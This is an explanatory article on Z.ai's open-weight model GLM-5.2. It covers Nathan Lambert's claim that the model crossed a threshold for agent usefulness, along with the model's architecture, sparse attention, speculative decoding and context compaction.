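# GLM-5.2 as a threshold for open-weight agents

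## What is GLM-5.2, and what is an open-weight agent?

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It takes in and produces only text and is used mainly for programming. Anyone may download, run and change it without paying Z.ai. Models available on these terms had existed for years, including several from Z.ai, but GLM-5.2 drew unusual attention for its performance as an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands).

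Two commentators reached different verdicts on GLM-5.2 within days. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, concluded in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that it was the first open model to work well as a general agent in ordinary coding tools, a threshold Lambert had already described. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, concluded in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that it was probably the strongest open model, but still well behind the best closed ones and hard to find a use for.

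### Open weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Running the model means doing arithmetic with them on a piece of text to predict what comes next. The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and customers send text and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights.

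GLM-5.2's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). That is far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so many users still rent the model from a hosting company, though they can choose which one. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on a personal blog, found nine companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter the day after the weights came out.

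Sources give two different parameter counts for the same model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai gives 744 billion on *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison gives 753 billion, which matches the exact count of 753,329,940,480 numbers in the released files, as reported in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Z.ai's technical report on the parent model, *GLM-5* (2026), notes that its totals leave out the two tables that convert text into numbers at the start and numbers back into text at the end. Based on the dimensions in that report, the tables account for about 1.9 billion parameters, so most of the difference remains unexplained.

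GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to process each token. A token is a short word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write text and providers charge for it. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, and as Sebastian Raschka explains, each token passes through eight of them plus one block that all tokens share. The host needs enough memory for the whole model, but only as much computation per token as a much smaller model would need.

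Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that lets anyone use the weights, including commercially, and copy, modify or sell them, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The licence offers no warranty. Z.ai also advertises "no regional limits" in its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*.

"Open-weight" describes GLM-5.2 more accurately than "open source", the term Z.ai uses. An outsider with the weights can run the model, inspect it and train it further, but could not rebuild it from scratch. The *GLM-5* report describes the kinds of material the company trained on (web pages, code, mathematics and science texts) but does not supply the material. Z.ai does share slime, the software it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

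### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose that an online shop's software takes a discount off twice whenever a customer reloads the checkout page. A programmer opens a coding tool in the shop's repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history, and types a description of the fault. What follows might go like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the programmer's message and a list of available tools: search the files, open a file, edit a file, run a command.
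2. The model generates a request to search for the word "discount". A model on its own can only produce text, so the harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
3. The model's next outputs open two of the files and edit one of them, so that the page checks for an existing discount before subtracting another.
4. The model then requests a run of the project's tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. One fails, because the edit has broken gift cards. The harness passes back the error message.
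5. A second edit repairs the gift cards. All the tests pass, and the model writes a short summary for the programmer.

*Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025) distinguishes two styles of programming with AI. In vibe coding, a person describes what the program should do, receives code and tests it by hand. In agentic coding, the agent acts inside a working environment and runs the tests itself.

Developers test agents on similar tasks. For the *GLM-5* report, Z.ai assembled 85 tasks from server-side software, including bug fixes and new features, in six programming languages. For each task, the agent received a plain-language description of the change and a sealed copy of the project. Z.ai counted it as solved only if the result passed all of the task's five to ten hand-written tests. In the shop example, an agent that stopped after the first edit would have scored nothing.

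Claude Code is one of the best-known harnesses. Anthropic built it around its own Claude models, but users can connect it to others, and Lambert tried GLM-5.2 that way.

At every step, the model works from the accumulated conversation, which includes the original request, the contents of each file it has opened and each error message. The context window limits how much of this it can take into account at once. GLM-5.1, the previous version, had a window of 200,000 tokens, and GLM-5.2 has one of about a million, or very roughly 750,000 English words. The discount bug would fit easily into either, but a long-horizon task, which takes an agent hours and hundreds of steps, may not. When the window fills up, the harness has to delete or summarise older material, and the agent can then lose the reason for an edit it made two hours earlier.

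Models of this kind also generate reasoning before they act, such as working out why the discount applies twice before touching any file. The thinking effort setting controls how much they reason. GLM-5.2 has two levels, High and Max, and defaults to Max. Users can also switch reasoning off. More reasoning tends to produce better decisions, but uses more tokens and takes longer.

The restriction to text matters little for the discount bug, which is all text. It would matter more if the complaint were that a button overlaps the price on a phone screen, because the programmer could not just paste in a screenshot. Z.ai makes separate models that accept images, but Willison notes that the latest, GLM-5V-Turbo, does not have open weights.

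### Z.ai and the GLM-5 models

Z.ai began in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a company incubated at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Caixin Global (2025). It still uses the name Zhipu in China, and SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup Z.ai seeks $560M raise in Hong Kong IPO listing* (2025) gives its legal name as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company had a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025.

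The US government had by then put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* reports that Zhipu was added in January 2025 over an allegation that it was working with China's military. The *GLM-5* report emphasizes that the model is compatible with seven makes of Chinese chip, including Huawei's Ascend.

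GLM-5 came out in February 2026. Z.ai designed it for long engineering jobs and put its size at 744 billion parameters, about twice that of GLM-4.5. The company first released it anonymously on OpenRouter as Pony Alpha and asked users to guess what it was. By Z.ai's preliminary tally, a quarter of users thought it was an unreleased Claude model.

GLM-5.1 kept the architecture of GLM-5. SemiAnalysis compared the two models' published configuration files and found that they differed only in a software version number. Z.ai writes that GLM-5 and earlier models tended to make some quick gains on a problem and then stop making progress, even with more time, whereas GLM-5.1 could keep improving its solution over hundreds of rounds.

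GLM-5.2 builds on GLM-5.1, with a larger context window and a way of searching it that takes less compute. Z.ai released it on 13 June 2026 to subscribers of the GLM Coding Plan, its paid service for programmers, and published the weights on 16 June. From then on, Z.ai no longer controlled who could run the model. A successor, GLM-5.3, followed on 14 August and uses the same base model with further training.

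### Claude Opus 4.5 and the end of 2025

Lambert's threshold refers to a particular closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Over the following weeks, programmers who ran it in Claude Code began to say that they could hand over whole tasks and expect usable results. In a short note of 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had improved only slightly on earlier models but had crossed an "invisible capability line", and could suddenly solve a large class of harder coding problems.

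*November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 paired with Claude Code. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming and now directs agents. It says the Christmas holidays also helped by giving busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models.

All of this is testimony, and at least one standard test of the period barely showed the change. SWE-rebench tests whether models can fix recent, real bugs from public repositories, and its results alone would have suggested that open models had already caught up. In the January 2026 results, which the *GLM-5* report reproduces, Opus 4.5 fixed 43.8% of the bugs and Z.ai's older GLM-4.7 fixed 41.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

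Z.ai also tested its models on chains of tasks, in which each change to the code builds on the one before. But on this longer work, even GLM-5 remained well behind Opus 4.5. Z.ai attributed this to accumulating errors, since a poor edit early in the chain can break something that only a later test reveals.

A small improvement might then feel like a large one, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will finish a 100-step task on about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will finish on about 90%. A programmer would have to watch the first agent constantly but could reasonably leave the second alone for an hour. These figures are only an illustration, since real agents do recover from some mistakes, as the one in the shop example did.

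### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

GLM-5.2 appeared while the strongest closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was unavailable. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from access, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

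Z.ai's subscribers therefore got GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction began. Lambert found the Saturday launch odd and suspected that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of researchers' irritation with Anthropic, which had built undisclosed safeguards against some AI research into its model. For the first two and a half weeks after the launch, people who tried GLM-5.2 could not compare it with Fable 5 on the same task.

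## What threshold was Nathan Lambert watching, and why did he say GLM-5.2 had crossed it?

On 26 May 2026, eighteen days before GLM-5.2 reached its first subscribers, Lambert wrote in Interconnects (2026) that open models had not yet had their "true agent moment". He measured the wait from December 2025, when people were excited about Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Almost half a year had passed without an open equivalent, and Lambert guessed that the full wait could be 12 months or more. On 22 June, he declared that the wait was over.

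### A test in daily use

Lambert suggested looking at whether an open model becomes very useful inside an agent harness. Discussions of open models tend to focus instead on how many months they trail closed ones, which most people estimate from benchmark scores. He thought the change with Opus 4.5 had been so obvious that nobody would need to argue over which benchmark to trust when an open model brought the same change.

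Lambert's threshold was an experience he had described in January in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, not a score or a list of tasks. He had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months, and the lead had seemed to pass back and forth between Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Then, within a few weeks, he found that he could type a description of a program and get the program, which he compared to trying ChatGPT for the first time. He also said the agent was much easier to use for building something new than for changing a large commercial product, where the code has to meet stricter standards.

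The threshold covers more than programming. Claude Code works through the command line, so it can operate most of a computer, and people had begun to use it for email, calendars and notes. On 1 June, Lambert wrote in Interconnects (2026) that "coding agent" is an odd name for tools that are really general agents, and that they are so capable because they write a lot of code. This is why he used the words "general agent" in his verdict on GLM-5.2.

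In May, Lambert also predicted "an explosion in usage" if an open model reached this level for as little as $5 a month. For comparison, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gave a price of $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. At those prices, $5 would have paid for a million tokens of reading and no writing. An agent that rereads a growing conversation at every step can use that many tokens in one long session.

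### Why Lambert expected a longer wait

Throughout the spring, Lambert had argued that closed models were more robust than open models with similar benchmark scores. A robust model keeps working when a task is unlike those in its training or when a session runs long. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he wrote that closed models had useful qualities that benchmarks did not capture. These qualities matter most to someone who brings the model a new kind of problem every day, and less to a company that repeats one narrow task thousands of times. Lambert expected open models to do well at such repetitive work.

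In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the weakness was noticeable in use. Open models handled long contexts less well, and their users had to clear the agent's context and restart more often than users of Claude or Codex. He still thought open and closed models were far closer than many people had expected.

Part of his explanation concerns how labs train agents. Reinforcement learning needs practice environments, such as a copy of a software project with a program that checks the model's work. A lab that builds environments resembling a public benchmark can raise its model's score on that benchmark more than it improves the model elsewhere. Lambert believed that the leading Chinese labs did slightly more of this than the leading American ones, because looking close to the frontier helps them raise money and attract users. He denied that this explained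 all their progress. The American labs also pay large sums for new environments, which the labs following them can often buy later at a steep discount.

The other part is that Anthropic can develop Claude's weights, its tools and Claude Code to suit one another, while an open model has to run on many companies' machines and in many harnesses, none of which its developer controls. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* in March that this was a clear advantage for closed models and that the gap was more likely to grow than to shrink.

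Lambert cited Google in support of his view. Gemini 3 had excellent benchmark scores, but he saw little sign of people using it as an agent. In late May Google still had nothing he considered a real competitor to Claude Code or Codex, despite having far more computing power than any Chinese lab. He reasoned that if Google could not build one soon, the open labs probably would not either. But Lambert also allowed that Google might be shaping its models for search and YouTube, which weakens the argument, because Google's lack of a competitor may reflect its priorities rather than the difficulty of building one.

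Lambert had been less pessimistic in February, when he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. He expected open models to stay close behind only in coding, because GitHub supplies so much public code to learn from and programs can check much of the work automatically. His guess of 12 months or more was therefore about usefulness in particular, which he expected to arrive well after the scores did.

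### The trial and the first reports

Lambert wrote in Interconnects on 22 June that GLM-5.2 is the first open model that "feels right in coding harnesses as a general agent".

Lambert tried GLM-5.2 briefly. He rented it from Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, and found it very easy to connect to Claude Code. He had it help make material for a course he was preparing on post-training, the later stage of training in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. The model's abilities "immediately felt right" to him, though he still wanted to try other harnesses and hosts.

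Lambert had a recurring problem in which Claude Code, or the documentation in his repository, would sometimes try to send an image to GLM-5.2, which accepts only text. The Fireworks connection then stopped working until he cleared the context by hand. He considered this minor, but it would matter more to someone who works with many screenshots, because clearing the context also erases the agent's record of what it has read and done. The problem came from how the harness, host and model fit together, an area where he had said in March that closed products have the advantage.

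Users had already connected an open model to Claude Code in July 2025. The model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Lambert noted this at the time in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. A year later, he reported that an open model now worked well enough in Claude Code for general use.

Lambert had to rely on what other people said when he called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model to cross the threshold. He knew from experience that it felt right, but he admitted that he was overdue in trying Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.1, the most obvious candidates for having crossed it earlier.

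Lambert cited two public rankings. On Arena's leaderboard for agents, GLM-5.2 was the only open model ranked among the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had to run at its highest thinking effort to match Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking turned off, so it was still some way behind. GLM-5.2 also ranked above Claude Fable 5 on Design Arena, which compares models on visual design, though Lambert warned that this benchmark has a mixed reputation, particularly among designers.

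The personal reports were more enthusiastic. Lambert wrote that almost everyone he respected among AI researchers and commentators had praised GLM-5.2 after using it, and he quoted the chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, who was "almost shocked" at how well it coded. Latent Space's *GLM > GPT?* (2026), a round-up covering 17 and 18 June, included similar praise. Jeremy Howard, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, rated it no worse than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in his own work, apart from its inability to see images. Another user, Mat Velloso, called it the first open model good enough to be a "daily driver", the model a person uses by default.

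Latent Space's editors had reason to be careful, because they had often seen open models score well and then fall out of use within a month. They thought GLM-5 had deserved the attention it got and GLM-5.1 had not, which is some evidence of a real difference between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. But the weights had been public for two days, so nobody could yet know whether GLM-5.2 would still be in use after a month.

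### 204 days

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 204 days later, on 16 June 2026. Lambert gave the gap as 6.8 months, which assumes 30-day months; using the average month length, it is 6.7. He placed the gap "square in" the six to nine months by which many people thought Chinese open models trailed American closed ones, although it is nearer the bottom of that range than the middle.

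Lambert's own posts leave the starting date open to dispute. In January he found it odd that Claude Code had seemed to improve at least some weeks after it got Opus 4.5, and he suspected a small change to the product. In May he dated the jump to December, and in June to around the start of 2026. Counting from 1 January, the gap is 166 days, or about 5.5 months, which would be the fairer figure if a change in Claude Code produced the jump. November is the right starting point if Opus 4.5 could do the work from its first day and people needed the holidays to find out.

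Benchmarks give yet another date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran a set of agent benchmarks on the leading models of each period. They found that Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 on the combined score in roughly the third week of April, 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 came out. Five weeks later, Lambert was still waiting for an open equivalent. If his June verdict was right, an open model matched Opus 4.5 in usefulness about two months after one overtook it on the benchmarks. In May he had been prepared for that delay to be seven months or more.

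The same tests support Lambert's distrust of scores. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, but Cloutier and colleagues report that it was not better to use, because Anthropic had put more work into its harness and Codex was still cruder. A model can evidently score higher on agent benchmarks and still work less well for programmers, so it was reasonable not to conclude from Kimi K2.6's scores that it had crossed the threshold.

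Lambert wrote that the result surprised him. American labs had been adding computing power very quickly for about a year, and he had expected their lead to grow. He considered whether it still might, because Claude Fable 5 depended more on scale than the Opus models did and so could be harder to match, but he did not find this explanation satisfactory. A month later he was still puzzled. In July, in *Open models recap*, he and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect and records podcasts with him, discussed the possibility that Chinese labs get better models for the same money, whether because of lower pay, better-trained researchers or because catching up costs less than inventing. Brand also thought that the Chinese labs' supply of chips had grown.

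### DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and the "one way door"

Lambert wrote that only one earlier open release, DeepSeek R1, had brought AI researchers together in this way. Like GLM-5.2, R1 generated long reasoning before it answered. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with far fewer resources, released R1 and its weights 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

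The next day, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Lambert accepted R1 as a true replication of o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged $60. Still, he wrote that it would take a lot of work to establish how close the two models really were. If he had to choose, he would pick OpenAI, which he thought was less inclined to pursue evaluation results at the expense of usefulness.

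In June 2026 Lambert saw the same pattern again. A closed lab had introduced a new kind of product, many people assumed only a very rich company could make it, and then an open lab made one too. He thought the open lab's success had been less certain this time, because a working agent depends on tools, a harness and larger, more expensive models.

But the two releases mattered in different ways. Much of the excitement over R1 was about how it was trained. DeepSeek described the four stages of training, and Lambert spent most of his post on them, expecting other researchers to build on the work at once. When he wrote about GLM-5.2, he passed over the technical details and asked whether people liked working with it. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks on which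 Anthropic built its revenue. "No one" is surely too strong, but if they are roughly right, R1 is a good precedent for the surprise that GLM-5.2 caused but not for how people are likely to use it.

The comparison also leaves open how close GLM-5.2 came to the best closed models. Mowshowitz thought it was probably closer to the frontier than R1 had been. Lambert seems to have disagreed. In July, he wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot's new model would bring open models the closest they had been since R1, which implies that GLM-5.2 was further behind than Kimi K3 or R1.

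Lambert had announced a "DeepSeek moment" once before, for Kimi K2 in July 2025. He took K2 as evidence that DeepSeek was not the only Chinese lab that could produce a model of that quality. He expected the public to react more slowly to K2 than it had to DeepSeek's R1, partly because R1 had been the first model to let users read its reasoning and partly because people were already used to the idea that a strong model could be cheap to train. In his June post, he wrote that GLM-5.2 had "well exceeded" K2 and called its step "more of a one way door for AI progress".

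He did not explain the phrase. In one sense it is true of every open release, including K2 and R1, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so he must have meant something more. In the next paragraph, he attributed Anthropic's revenue largely to Claude being the only model that could really do this kind of work, and he described GLM-5.2 as the first of many credible alternatives. This suggests that the door refers to the end of Claude's monopoly.

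Whether open models can win customers from Anthropic depends on what those customers want next. On 1 June, in Interconnects, Lambert had argued that people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best one. He would have paid $2,000 a month himself. If he is right, an open model that matches the previous winter's best closed model may win much less business than its quality suggests, because customers will already be using something better. That argument is compatible with his post on GLM-5.2 only if much of the market is less demanding than he is, which he believed it was. He expected businesses to use open models for cheaper and more repetitive work, and he noted that programmers had started to use different models for planning, for the main coding and for smaller jobs given to subagents.

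### Can gradual progress produce a sudden change?

It would be reasonable to object that benchmark scores climbed steadily from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2, and that a "threshold" is just the point at which commentators got excited. But a steady gain in reliability can change a programmer's decision all at once. Take a job that needs 60 minutes by hand, and suppose that instructing the agent and checking its work needs 45. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the job by hand after all. The average time with the agent is then

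45 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes,

where p is the agent's chance of success. At 70% this comes to 63 minutes, and the agent is a waste of time. At 80% it is 57, and the agent is worth using. After a few weeks of good results the programmer may check less closely, and if checking and instructing fall to 20 minutes the average drops to 32. The numbers are invented, but they show how ten points of reliability could separate a tool that someone tries and abandons from one that they use every day.

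One person's trial cannot show when the threshold is crossed for everyone, because each programmer's break-even point depends on how hard the work is to check and how much harm a mistake would do. Someone writing course material, where flaws are easy to see and correct, will reach it well before someone maintaining a bank's payment system. Lambert's experience is good evidence that GLM-5.2 had passed his break-even point for that job.

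His evidence for the wider claim was a few days of his own use and about a week of other people's. He described no side-by-side comparison with Opus 4.5, and he ran GLM-5.2 in a version of Claude Code six months newer than the one that had impressed him in January. Anthropic's improvements to Claude Code may therefore explain some of what "felt right". A fair test would give the same person both models in the same version of Claude Code, without revealing which was which. The enthusiasts were also self-selected, since people who try a new model and go back to their old one seldom post about it.

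However, Lambert was slow to make this call. He publicly advocates for open models, but in February he complained that excitement over each new one was usually overblown. His own published forecast also contradicted this call, and people more often bias their impressions toward their predictions than against them.

After another month of use, assessments were more modest. In the July podcast, Lambert told his colleague Brand that people he met in San Francisco said they used GLM-5.2 for part of their coding work. Brand used it too, mostly because Prime Intellect had a very fast internal connection to it. Brand rated it "Sonnet-ish", after Anthropic's middle range of models, which ranks below Opus. Brand did not specify a version, however, and a newer Sonnet can match an older Opus. Brand liked GLM-5.2 for clean-up jobs and other routine work, but suggested Kimi K3 as the main agent, with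 GLM-5.2 working under it. Brand was describing a fast, dependable assistant, with much less enthusiasm than there had been in January.

### What later evidence could check

Lambert's claim that GLM-5.2 "felt right" in June can be checked only against more testimony. Three of his other claims are easier to test.

Lambert called GLM-5.2 the first of many open models that would offer a credible alternative to Claude, and he expected more soon. That prediction has held up well. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, exactly a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026), Philipp Dubach reports much the same experience as Lambert's. He found K3 usable in an existing Claude Code setup, though he still preferred Opus for difficult coding decisions. GLM-5.3 followed in August. By December, Lambert and Brand were discussing an American model in *Podcast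 #21* (2026), Amazon's Ergo, which scored above GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The second claim is that usage would explode. Lambert repeated it in June, saying "Here we are", but without the $5-a-month condition he had attached in May. A disappointing rise could therefore mean that GLM-5.2 was not good enough, or only that it was too expensive. An early rise would also be hard to interpret, because Claude Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July and some customers may have been looking for a substitute. Lambert himself thought the ban was giving GLM-5.2 time to establish itself, so usage in the autumn is better evidence than usage in June.

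Third, he expected serious pressure on prices, above all from organisations with very large Anthropic bills. He still expected Anthropic to grow, because he thought demand would keep rising. The pressure depends on hosting companies competing to offer the same open model for less, which requires spare computing capacity. Lambert wrote in a November essay that they lacked this capacity because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much of it, which left them little reason to undercut one another.

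## How was GLM-5.2 built to work on one task for hours?

An agent that works for hours builds up a very long conversation, which the model has to take into account for every token it writes. Z.ai had to make this affordable for the companies that host the model. It also had to train the model on very long attempts, where a single pass or fail at the end is the only evidence of which of several hundred steps were good.

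### Sparse attention

In each layer, a language model uses a calculation called attention to compare the current token with earlier ones, give each earlier token a weight, and draw information mainly from those with high weights. This is how the definition of a discount function that the agent read an hour ago can influence the line it is writing now. If the model compares every token with every earlier one, doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the computation attention requires.

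GLM-5 and its successors use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which avoids most of this work. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token a quick relevance score. The layer then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 1% of a 200,000-token conversation.

Z.ai added the indexer to a model it had already trained with ordinary attention. For the first 1,000 steps, it trained only the indexer, to predict which tokens the ordinary attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model on 20 billion more tokens, whereas DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion for the same conversion. The *GLM-5* report calls the method "lossless by construction", which is a little too strong. The score fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on one 128,000-token test that requires combining facts from several documents. The sparse version matched or beat the original on three other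 tests of that length.

Methods that use less compute did much worse. When Z.ai limited every second layer of a small model to nearby tokens, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell by 30 points at 128,000 tokens. A long-running agent often needs a detail from much earlier in its context, so choosing tokens by content rather than by distance makes sense.

### IndexShare

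The indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each comparison takes little compute, but with a million tokens of context, the indexer makes a million comparisons for every new token in each of the model's 78 layers.

Much of this work is redundant, since *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers select 70% to 100% of the same tokens. GLM-5.2 therefore runs the indexer in every fourth layer and reuses its list of tokens in the next three, with a few exceptions among the early layers. Z.ai calls this IndexShare. Raschka explains that the four layers share only the list, and each still calculates its own weights and output.

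Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 needs 2.9 times less computation per token at a length of one million tokens. From this it is possible to estimate how much of the work the indexer had been doing. If the indexer accounted for a share x of the computation, and sharing removes three quarters of that, then

1 / (1 − 0.75x) = 2.9, so x ≈ 0.87.

The indexer, meant to reduce computation, would have been doing about 87% of the arithmetic. This inference assumes that the whole saving comes from sharing and that sharing removes exactly three quarters of the indexer's work.

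The same assumptions give rough figures for shorter conversations, because the indexer's work per token grows with length while the rest stays about the same:

| Length of conversation (tokens) | Indexer's share before IndexShare | Reduction in computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 1.05 times |
| 100,000 | 41% | 1.4 times |
| 200,000 | 58% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 87% | 2.9 times |

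IndexShare saves almost no computation in a short chat. It helps in the long sessions Z.ai had in mind, but at a million tokens the indexer would still account for over 60% of the remaining computation.

The model's speed improves by less than the cut in computation would suggest, because a computer also spends time moving data around. Bai and colleagues measured speeds on a model with 30 billion parameters. With three quarters of the indexers removed, it read a 200,000-token prompt in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5, and wrote 86 tokens a second instead of 58. For GLM-5 itself they removed only half, and their paper gives the speedup as about 1.2 times in one place and at least 1.3 times in another. IndexShare saves little memory, since the model still has to store data about every earlier token, and that storage remains a large part of the cost of running it.

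Careless sharing can lower quality, because a layer that reuses a list cannot select anything outside it. Bai and colleagues found that sharing works poorly in some layers, particularly early ones, and that removing indexers at regular intervals from a finished model made it noticeably worse. One remedy was to search for the layers that could best do without an indexer. The other was to train each remaining indexer to match the average attention pattern of all the layers that would use its list. With this training, the model worked about as well as the original even when indexers were removed at regular intervals.

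GLM-5.2 has a regular pattern, so it depends on this second kind of training. Z.ai introduced the sharing while it was still training the base model, which gave the indexers time to adapt. The training sequences at that stage were 128,000 tokens long, about an eighth of the context window that Z.ai advertises.

Later work suggests the method could still be improved. In *LatentIndex*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) let layers share the indexer's stored data while each layer chooses its own tokens. They tested this on GLM-5 and a DeepSeek model without retraining either, and it captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the important attention than IndexCache did. They did not test it against a model trained to share, as GLM-5.2 was. According to Raschka, Tencent has adopted IndexShare for its Hy4 models.

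### Drafting several tokens at once

A model normally generates one token per pass through its layers. GLM-5.2 speeds this up with speculative decoding, in which a small extra layer drafts the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. Checking six tokens takes little longer than generating one because much of the time in each pass is spent fetching the model's weights from memory.

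The check can be set up so that using the draft doesn't change the full model's probability of writing each word. Suppose the full model would choose "discount" as the next word 60% of the time and "price" 40% of the time, while the draft layer proposes "discount" 80% of the time and "price" 20%. The full model accepts "price" whenever the draft layer proposes it, and accepts "discount" with probability 60/80, or 75%. If it rejects "discount", it writes "price" instead. "Discount" then appears 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, the same as if the full model had chosen the word without a draft.

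In this example the full model accepts 80% of drafted tokens. The general rule, as *TVP* (2026) sets out, is that the acceptance rate equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here, p is the full model's probability for each possible token, q is the draft layer's, and the sum runs over all tokens. In the example, TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

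Z.ai made several changes to this process. The draft layer now selects relevant earlier tokens once, for the first token of the draft, and reuses that selection and the stored data for the rest. Z.ai also adopted the probabilistic check described above, known as rejection sampling, and trained the draft layer to reduce TV over the whole draft. Together, these changes raised the average accepted length from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens, or 20%. Raschka points out that Z.ai's table does not show how much IndexShare would have contributed alone, because each row adds to the one before.

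The check dates from 2023, but the training objective comes from *Breaking Entropy Bounds*, a 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team found that drafts fail more often when the full model is less certain of its next word, and that reinforcement learning tends to make it less certain. This affects rejection sampling less than it affects always drafting the most likely token. Training on the whole draft also makes sense because the full model discards everything after the first rejected token. If a draft has seven tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, the model accepts 3.2 on average; at 85%, it accepts 3.9.

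A 20% longer accepted draft means roughly 14% to 17% fewer passes through the full model, depending on whether Z.ai's count includes the extra token that the full model adds after each check. *REAL Loss* (2026) treats accepted length as only a proxy for speed, since drafting and checking also take time. The new figures can't be compared with the 2.76 that Z.ai reported for GLM-5, because that test used four drafting steps, which can yield at most five tokens per pass. The new 5.47 must therefore come from longer drafts.

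Generating text faster also speeds up training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce huge numbers of attempts. The Qwen team reported that its changes made such training up to 1.8 times faster overall.

### Summarising and carrying on

A long task can fill even a million-token context, and a model may use a very long context poorly before it is full. Z.ai found that GLM-5's accuracy in web research dropped substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens. Deleting all tool results except those from the last five rounds raised its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 55.3% to 62.0%.

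A coding agent cannot always throw old material away, so it summarises that material, a process called compaction. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Z.ai used in training GLM-5.2. When the context window is nearly full, the model is told to write down the original goal, what it has done, what it has learned, which errors remain and what to do next. It then continues with only that summary and the last two rounds of work.

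A bad summary can ruin an attempt that was going well. If the shop agent forgets to note that its first edit broke gift cards, it may make the same edit again. Li and colleagues tested how much summaries matter by changing only the model that wrote them and keeping the same coding model. The share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

They therefore trained the model to write summaries as part of the task. If the final code passes the tests, the training rewards the summaries along with everything else, without scoring them separately. During training, the summaries became longer and more detailed.

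### Why Z.ai stopped comparing attempts in groups

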